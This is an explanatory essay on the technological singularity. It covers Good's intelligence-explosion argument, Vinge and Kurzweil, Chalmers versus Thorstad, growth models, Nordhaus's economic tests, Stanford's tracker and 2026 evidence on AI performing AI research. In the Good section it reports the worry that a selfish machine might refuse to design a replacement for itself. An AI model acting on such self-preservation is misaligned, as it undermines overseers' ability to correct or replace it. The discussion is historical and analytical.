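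The two explanations for the decline, remote work and AI, may be stages of one process. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks exchanged as files and messages, which made them easy to hand to a machine. Bolle's motto for punched cards, "First organize, then mechanize", describes the same sequence. If Deming is right, statistics that assign the decline to one cause or the other will mislead, because remote work helped AI replace beginners.

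Either way, growth in other occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed jobs among the young. In 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations held 57 percent of jobs at ages 22 to 25. An 11 percent fall in those jobs cut total employment at those ages by about six points, and growth elsewhere restored about four, leaving a fall of 2 percent while employment in every older group grew. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could take other office jobs, but the growth for today's young workers has come in less exposed occupations, and the least exposed are mostly manual work, cleaning and health care. One would expect this if a single system covered most office work, but it is partly a result of the method, because the economists sorted the occupations by what a language model can do. The payroll figures also count jobs without following the people who would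 have held them.

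## How a technological singularity differs from a threshold of capability

A threshold of capability is a level of ability, such as being able to do most office work. In a technological singularity, machines, or technology in general, improve so fast that forecasting fails or progress has no limit. A very capable system may improve slowly and a limited one may improve fast, so a singularity is not simply a higher threshold of capability. People often treat it as one, which is understandable because writers have used the word "singularity" for at least three different ideas.

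### A remark in an obituary

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The value of $1/(10-t)$, for example, is 1 when $t$ is 9, 100 when $t$ is 9.99, and undefined when $t$ is 10.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam connected the word "singularity" with technology in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the man who had set out the design of the EDVAC. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster pace of technology and of changes in human life, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam didn't date the conversation, make clear which of them chose the word, or mention intelligent machines in that sentence.

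In his own 1955 Fortune essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had been able to continue safely because it could keep spreading over more territory, and that the world had now become too small for it. His worry was about growth running into a limit, which is nearly the opposite of growth without one.

### Good's argument, step by step

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea that machines would improve themselves to Alan Turing and the British statistician I. J. Good. Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one.

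Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined how this might start. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it.

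The version that people still quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
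5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 follows from the definition, so it is hard to dispute, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. A better machine may be only slightly better, and each round of improvement may take longer or improve less than the last. Step 2 also covers only the thinking part of making a machine, and someone still has to run the experiments and build the factories.

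Good's definition also sets a higher bar than any of the usual definitions of AGI. A machine that only matched people at designing machines would improve the designs at about the rate people already do, unless it ran much faster or in many copies. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed the second possibility, a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers.

In 1962 Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

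### Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's curve

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its modern use. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, whether in computers, in networks that "wake up", in people closely linked to machines or in people improved by biologists. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

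Vinge argued for a sharp break by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials faster still would be as far from people as people are from the lower animals. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

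Vernor Vinge's "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) is unusual in describing what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that faster chips require, leaving very powerful computers but no superhuman intelligence. Progress in ordinary processors did slow, although later than that, and AI kept improving on graphics chips.

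The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity". In 2005 he defined it as a period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed", according to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011). He expected the twenty-first century to bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the current rate. That figure follows if the rate of progress doubles every ten years and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade is then worth 20 years of progress at the current rate, the second 40, and all ten together 20,460.

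*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* found this definition vaguer than the earlier ones, which is fair. But on the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described something closer to Good's idea. He predicted that machine intelligence would redesign itself in ever quicker cycles until people without enhancements could no longer follow, and he put the date at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached that date. He extrapolated the price of computing to predict that a thousand dollars would buy about $10^{17}$ computations per second by the early 2030s, then combined that with a guess about how much computing it would take to disrupt society.

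Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps the 2045 date but puts more weight on people. According to the publisher's summary, he expects people to connect their brains directly to AI by then and become a million times more intelligent. By that account, the horizon exists only for people who don't make that connection.

Several of the predicted dates have passed. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine for 1978 and later for some time before 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about AI, predicted a singularity by 2021 in an essay he has since marked obsolete. These failed predictions cast more doubt on the forecasters' timing than on the argument for a singularity, which doesn't depend on any date.

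### Three ideas under one name

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) tries to state the argument rigorously, and he credits Yudkowsky with sorting uses of the word "singularity" into three schools.

| Idea | Main source | What it asserts | Does it need machines that surpass people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology improves at an ever faster but regular pace | No |
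| Event horizon | Vinge | Nobody can predict what happens after a certain point | In Vinge's version, yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Good | Machines design better machines, which design better ones still | At least at designing machines |

These ideas can conflict. Kurzweil could name the year 2045 because he thought the curve was regular enough to extend, whereas Vinge thought that models stop working at the singularity. The point where prediction fails also depends on who is predicting. People can fail to foresee a slow, ordinary change, as most did with the effect of phones on bank branches, and a fast change can be predictable if it follows a known curve.

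People now also use "singularity" for any rapid progress. Sam Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then listed the kinds of AI he expected in 2026 and 2027, though nobody past the horizon Vinge described could make such predictions. Altman wrote that AI was helping to speed up AI research, but he called this only a larval version of self-improvement.

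Chalmers reserves the word for the intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He separates three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+", which is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
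- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war, a ban or a decision not to go on. Claims that AGI has arrived bear only on the first premise. To get from the first premise to the second, Chalmers argues that engineers will probably build AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve. Machine learning is extendible because someone can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer, whereas having children is not, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Large language models have so far fitted his description well.

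The third premise needs the most support. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, each machine is still more intelligent than the one before it, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first, however many generations follow.

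### The growth equation

A single equation separates these cases. Let $A$ be a system's capability on some scale, $c$ its growth rate when $A$ is 1, and $p$ a number that determines how growth responds to capability:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{p}$$

If $A$ starts at 1, the solution is

$$A(t) = \left[1 + (1-p)\,ct\right]^{1/(1-p)} \quad (p \neq 1), \qquad A(t) = e^{ct} \quad (p = 1)$$

The table gives the results with $c$ at 0.2 a year.

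| Year | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 20 | 9 | 54.6 | no value |

The difference is in how long $A$ takes to double. With $p$ at 1, $A$ doubles every three and a half years indefinitely. With $p$ at 0.5, the first doubling takes 4.1 years, the second 5.9 and the third 8.3. With $p$ at 1.5, the first three doublings take 2.9, 2.1 and 1.5 years. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years.

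Solomonoff's "speed explosion" is a steeper example. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. The intervals sum to four years, and the pattern corresponds to $p = 2$.

"Accelerating" can mean that the yearly gain is rising or that the percentage growth rate is rising. With $p$ at 0.5, capability grows by 0.21 in the first year and by 0.39 in the tenth, so the gains get bigger every year, but percentage growth falls from 21 to about 11 percent. A company on this curve could truthfully report a record improvement every year without ever coming near a singularity.

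The number $p$ combines two effects. One is how much a more capable system adds to the research that improves it, and the other is how much harder each further improvement becomes. Suppose the total research effort grows as $A^{s}$ and the effort needed for the next one percent improvement grows as $A^{d}$. Then the percentage growth rate is proportional to $A^{s-d}$, and

$$p = 1 + s - d$$

With $s$ at 1 and $d$ at 0.5 ($p = 1.5$), doubling the system's capability doubles the research effort and makes the next one percent improvement 1.41 times as hard, so growth speeds up by 41 percent. With $s$ at 0.5 and $d$ at 1 ($p = 0.5$), the effort rises 1.41 times while the difficulty doubles, so growth slows by 29 percent. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if $s$ stays greater than $d$.

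As Thorstad (2024) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom modeled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in line with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom assumed instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In his model, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

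### Where real growth would stop

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the entry for year 10 in the table marks the point where the equation stops describing anything. A more realistic version adds a ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{p}\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

With $p$ at 1.5 and a ceiling of 100, capability reaches 4 after 5.1 years, compared with 5 years without a ceiling, and 50 after 9.4 years, compared with 8.6. Growth then slows, and capability reaches 90 after 10.7 years and 99 after 11.9. The curves with and without a ceiling are almost identical for the first five years, so one can't tell from early data whether the ceiling is a hundred or a million. The height of the ceiling matters because Chalmers's kind of singularity requires a high one, though not an infinite one.

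A forecast of this kind has already gone wrong for world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an explosive growth curve to the historical figures, and the curve became infinite in November 2026. The population was then about 3 billion, and it is now a little over 8 billion. Growth slowed because people had fewer children, long before anyone ran out of room. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

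### Broad ability without an explosion

The equation also shows why crossing a capability threshold is weak evidence that a singularity will follow. If the breadth threshold is $A = 4$, the system with $p = 1.5$ reaches it in year 5, the one with $p = 1$ in about year 7, and the one with $p = 0.5$ in year 10. Each system has the same capability when it crosses the threshold, so nobody could tell from its abilities at that moment whether it was approaching a singularity.

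A broadly capable system could easily have $p$ below 1. Suppose it writes excellent code, drafts contracts and designs experiments, but each improvement to it requires a three-month training run on a building full of chips. Making the system smarter would do little to shorten the run, and each new idea may be harder to find than the last. The system might still cross an economic threshold by replacing a large share of office work.

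A singularity could also begin without broad capability. Chalmers points out that the process needs only a self-amplifying ability, meaning one where an increase in the ability brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might qualify. A program that was very good at improving programs and poor at everything else could in principle take off, although people would care much less unless other abilities improved along with it. Chalmers leaves open how many other abilities would improve.

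### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions are the weakest part of the argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that growth would then stay fast while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude.

His main evidence is that research gets harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He cites an estimate that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a period when the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

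The fall in chip research productivity does not by itself rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends as much on $s$ as on $d$. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, so $d$ is about 0.2. Each time the number of transistors doubled, the next one percent increase took about 14 percent more research effort. If each doubling had also raised research effort by more than 14 percent without anyone hiring more people, $p$ would have been above 1.

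But the chip industry raised its effort by spending more money and employing more people. Faster chips helped engineers design the next ones, though these figures don't measure by how much. The drug figures also suggest that $d$ varies a lot between fields. Nordhaus has proposed economic tests of whether such a feedback loop exists, and data on AI research are beginning to provide direct evidence about $s$.

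Small declines add up over many generations, which favours Thorstad's argument. Suppose the first gain in intelligence is 10 percent and each later gain is 5 percent smaller than the one before, so the gains run 10 percent, 9.5 percent, about 9 percent and so on. The machines never become more than about seven times as intelligent as the first, even though the gains barely change from one generation to the next.

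Chalmers had anticipated the objection and replied that a 10 percent increase in design ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that add up to more than a 10 percent gain. He argued that small differences between people already have large effects, and gave the example of Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when important discoveries were easier to make, can't show what happens later. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

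In his 2016 paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly distinguishes being good at a task from being able to improve one's ability at it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster cannot write chess programs. This is a good reply to people who treat every new benchmark record as a step toward an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker when applied to a system that can write software, including the software for training its successor.

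### Bottlenecks and speed

Even one slow step can slow the whole process, as card punching did for Hollerith's tabulator. If machines did nine tenths of AI research instantly, the research as a whole would go only ten times as fast. For AI, the slow steps might be mining materials, building chip factories and generating power. Thorstad also notes that transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and that circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

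Even with a bottleneck, fitting ten years of AI research into one would be extraordinary. But it would happen once, and further gains would then depend on the step that hadn't sped up. Believers in a singularity can reply that clever enough machines would find ways around the slow steps, for example by getting more out of existing chips. Chalmers thinks that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines, and that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence.

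He also argues that speed could partly make up for diminishing returns, since a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects. Vinge himself raised an objection to this, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Walsh similarly notes that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Speed helps most when a method already works but takes too long.

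Walsh's other point concerns problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Suppose a planner wants the best selection from a list of projects and can find it only by checking every combination. Each extra project doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a million times as fast can handle a list only about twenty projects longer. In practice, people settle for a good selection and find it quickly, so exponential difficulty is more of an obstacle to finding the best answer than to making progress. Walsh doubts that machines would improve at a runaway pace after surpassing people, but he doesn't argue that they will fail to surpass people.

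### What to measure

Thorstad also argues that computing power has grown exponentially while performance has grown linearly at best, citing a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 millionfold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

The conclusion depends on the scale, though. Every 400 Elo points in chess or Go multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in points is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers admits that the choice of scale can make or break his own argument, and asks only for a scale that matches people's ordinary idea of intelligence. (The choice can't rescue or remove everything. A logarithmic scale turns the curve for $p = 1$ into a straight line, but the curve for $p = 1.5$ still becomes infinite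 in year 10.)

Thorstad invited believers in a singularity to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year later, is the best candidate so far, since it has doubled every few months. But companies were also increasing the computing power they used for training over that period, so the trend doesn't show that AI systems were causing their own improvement. And no one has shown that a system with twice the time horizon is twice as good at AI research.

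### Choosing not to

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or the machines may decide to stop. Good worried that a selfish machine might see no advantage in creating a successor that could replace it. Vinge thought prohibition was hopeless, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage in business and war that a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else did it first. Officers and cadets at West Point told Chalmers much the same when he asked whether the American government might try to prevent such machines.

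The two philosophers also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that a long period of accelerating growth is so unusual that it needs unusually strong evidence, which nobody has supplied. Chalmers claims only an initial case for an explosion, and thinks that even a small chance of one is worth preparing for. Both could be right, since a reader can think a singularity unlikely, as Thorstad does, and still want somebody to measure $s$ and $d$.

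## Evidence on whether self-accelerating growth has begun

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" in a lecture at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He pointed to AI's progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. He described a loop in which AI helps people make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and better technology makes more capable AI possible. If that loop is already strong, either economic growth or AI research should be speeding up.

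### How an economy could run away

Nordhaus, who measured the fall in the cost of computing, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) what would happen if it continued. He defined an economic singularity as a boundary after which improvements in information technology make economic growth keep accelerating, and set the mark at growth of 20 percent a year. Cheap computing alone is not enough to reach it, because production also needs labour, energy and materials.

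The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2 percent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2. A standard formula for output $Y$ made with information capital $X$ (computers and software) and labour $L$ shows why this number matters:

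$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 X^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \text{elasticity} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The table keeps labour at 1 and increases information capital ten-thousandfold.

| Elasticity | Output, $X = 1$ | Output, $X = 100$ | Output, $X = 10{,}000$ | Capital's final share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 2,550 | 99% |

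With an elasticity of one half, output can never rise above 2, however cheap computing gets, because labour becomes the slow step, as card punching was for Hollerith. With an elasticity of 2, output rises almost in proportion to information capital.

Growth then accelerates because people can invest the extra output in more information capital. In Nordhaus's model, once capital earns nearly all income, the growth rate is

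$$g = h + s\,\frac{Y}{K}$$

where $h$ is the rate at which information capital improves, $s$ is the share of output people invest and $K$ is the amount of capital. Each unit of capital produces more every year, so $Y/K$ also rises at the rate $h$. Suppose $h$ is 10 percent and investment adds 5 points, so the economy grows by 15 percent a year. After 7 years investment adds 10 points, after 14 years 20 and after 21 years 40, which takes growth to 50 percent.

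Since $h$ stays the same throughout, this does not require a self-improving machine, so an economic singularity is possible without an intelligence explosion.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improved by 10 percent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages were rising by 200 percent a year in year 80, although workers' share of total income shrank toward zero. The wage result assumes all workers are alike. If machines can fully replace one group, that group's pay falls with the price of the machines, as pay for routine work does in Autor, Levy and Murnane's model. Nordhaus's example is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium until calculating machines arrived.

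### Six tests

Nordhaus turned the model into six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| What a singularity would bring | What Nordhaus found | In Stanford's tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: close to one | No: timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Faster productivity growth | No: about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Yes |
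| A rising share of income for capital | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio fell slowly | No: it could move either way |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | No | Not yet: no regular data |

Nordhaus then estimated how long the two positive trends would take to produce a singularity. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passed 80 percent. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a comparable share. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near", and kept that conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

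His conclusion that growth had not begun to accelerate was well supported, but his estimate of a century is much weaker. He got it by extending slow trends, and people who expect a singularity think those trends will break. His data also ended years before large language models came into wide use.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

Since June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, has kept a running version of these tests. Its *Transformation Tracker* (2026) follows twelve American indicators for signs of a transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

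Stanford dropped three of Nordhaus's tests for the reasons in the table. The ratio of capital to output is ambiguous because it may rise for years while companies build data centres and output has yet to respond, then fall if machines later produce most of the growth and each unit of capital yields more output. The elasticity is the most serious loss because the theory depends on it. However, when capital is growing faster than labour, an elasticity above one makes capital's share of income rise, so the share partly replaces the missing test.

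The new indicators include interest rates, energy use and the share of a good's price that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an electronic device. The maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $40 for its owners and spends $30 on parts. The parts supplier splits its $30 equally between workers and owners. Capital's share is $40 plus $15, or 55 percent of the price. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no paid labour at any stage.

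For each indicator, Stanford models the data from before 2020, in most cases starting in 1997, as a straight-line trend plus the usual fluctuations around it. It then simulates many possible histories after 2019 in which the indicator stays, on average, at the trend's 2010 level. Stanford judges the indicator by where its latest one-year average falls among the simulated averages.

| Verdict | Position in the simulated range | Indicators on 1 July 2026 |
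|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 20th percentile or lower | None |
| Neutral | Between the 20th and 80th | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics, and its highest value in any sector |
| Mild | 80th to below the 95th | Real interest rates; growth of electricity generation; information equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D capital |
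| Strong | 95th or higher | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation", but the evidence had grown slightly since May, when its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong.

Six of the twelve indicators came out mild or strong, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But three of the six measure software or information equipment in the capital stock, so they are not independent signs. The indicators that directly measure growth in output and in both types of productivity are all neutral.

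The two strong verdicts probably reflect older trends. Suppose capital's share of income was 40 percent in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year both before and since. By 2026 it would be 44.8 percent. Stanford compares the share with a range centred on the 2010 level, so it could easily score as strong evidence even though its growth rate did not change after ChatGPT appeared. Stanford chose this method deliberately, because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. Its notes on both indicators describe a historical upward trend "without signs of abatement", not a break in the trend.

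Nordhaus had already found that capital's share and information capital's share were rising, and that intellectual property, which includes software and R&D, was growing especially strongly. He also warned that mismeasurement and housing might explain much of the rise in capital's share.

### Whether the statistics would show it in time

One objection to relying on economic data is that they lag behind technology. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that productivity figures won't show the AI boom until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it. The effects of computers took decades to appear in the same statistics. Brynjolfsson has warned against relying on "lagging indicators", although the tracker he oversees is designed to favour direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators.

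There is good evidence that spending on AI is running ahead of its results. Five technology companies invested the equivalent of 2.3 percent of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33 percent in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Stanford's long-running AI100 study found that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in October that AI was raising demand well before it strengthened supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pits AI Benefits Against Economic Disruption*. A building boom on this scale could itself push up interest rates and electricity generation, two of the tracker's four mild signals.

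Because of the lag, the growth figures could be flat even if a singularity had begun. The lag is not evidence that one has, because the figures would look the same if AI were an ordinary general-purpose technology or an investment bubble.

Interest rates could also rise before companies reorganise. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them more. Real interest rates on American government bonds are elevated but, in Stanford's words, "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". This is evidence of what investors expect, and they can be wrong.

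Clark's most extreme scenario also falls short of Nordhaus's mark of 20 percent annual growth. Anthropic's economists modelled American GDP rising from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, which is growth of about 9.4 percent a year over four years. That would be very high by historical standards, but it is less than half of Nordhaus's mark.

### How much AI research AI does

A feedback loop should show up in AI research before it shows up in the national accounts. Public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up its own development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so the direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

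In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

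Anthropic produced these figures itself, using Slack messages and other internal records to build the index, and no outsider has repeated the measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to judge AI-generated work. Small errors could not explain the rise from 1 to 26 percent, but a change in how staff describe their work, or in how a model interprets those descriptions, might account for part of it.

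Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, which also depends on everything else the work needs. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research and development would go 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks would increase that speedup, and waiting for experiments to run would limit it.

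OpenAI made a similar claim in September, announcing in *Research acceleration* that it had built its "automated research intern". It means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, where the tasks would take a skilled person a few days. This, too, is a company's own measurement. Human direction evidently matters a lot, since OpenAI's agents working alone still fail at most tasks of even four to eight hours.

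OpenAI's spending on agents has risen much faster than their success rate. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison shows that the median researcher's agents used almost no computing in February, about $150 worth a day in June and about $600 by late August. By October the figure was $2,400. Researchers may be using the extra agents for work they would not have done before, but spending alone can't show whether that work is useful.

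### Checks from outside the companies

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The test is relevant to self-accelerating growth because Epoch's staff do research about AI, though that isn't the same as building models.

METR's test comes closer. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Two of the contest's most active contributors told METR that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and that most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each. By METR's very uncertain estimate, $10,000 would have paid for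 about four 1 percent gains by people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples on a tree. The robot saves the pickers time, but once the low apples are gone, the harvest again depends on how fast people can reach the high ones. A company could therefore truthfully report that agents made many improvements last month even if its long-run pace of progress had not changed much. But the gains continue if each new model can reach a little higher.

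Forecasts assume that self-accelerating growth will begin. According to a September 2026 report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, some tentative extrapolations in a paper by more than twenty researchers suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but neither date is evidence that the acceleration has begun.

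### Whether the research has sped up

Anthropic did not claim that its Mythos model had doubled the company's overall pace of progress. It estimated that doubling would take an uplift in staff productivity roughly ten times larger than the approximately fourfold one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that making every employee work five times as fast would be enough, and understands that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at about eight times.

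The disagreement is about how heavily research depends on people's time versus computing. A simple way to express this is to write the speed-up of research as the speed-up of labour raised to a power $a$, where a smaller $a$ means computing matters more. Each estimate then implies a value of $a$, and so a prediction of how much a fourfold speed-up of labour would speed up research.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Implied $a$ | Progress with a fourfold uplift |
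|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times as fast |

By all three estimates, a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace. Redwood's author also doubts the fourfold figure, because a gain that large would make him expect powerful AI much sooner. Later models may have helped more than Mythos did.

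Progress in AI sped up in 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown about 90 percent faster since April of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason before answering and with more reinforcement learning. AI-led research is very unlikely to have caused the speedup, since Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research work as late as February 2026.

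### How strong the loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the loop itself. It examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the outside supply of researchers and computing stopped growing. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration, which corresponds to a $p$ above 1 in the growth equation.

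They multiply three quantities to get the strength of the loop:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows.
2. How much a more capable model adds to research effort.
3. How much better algorithms raise a model's capability.

If the product is above one, each round of improvement sets off a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires a one-point gain on Epoch's index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that, since coding agents appeared, a one-point gain has raised it by 9 percent, which makes the product about 0.6. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening now, although the loop seems to be getting stronger.

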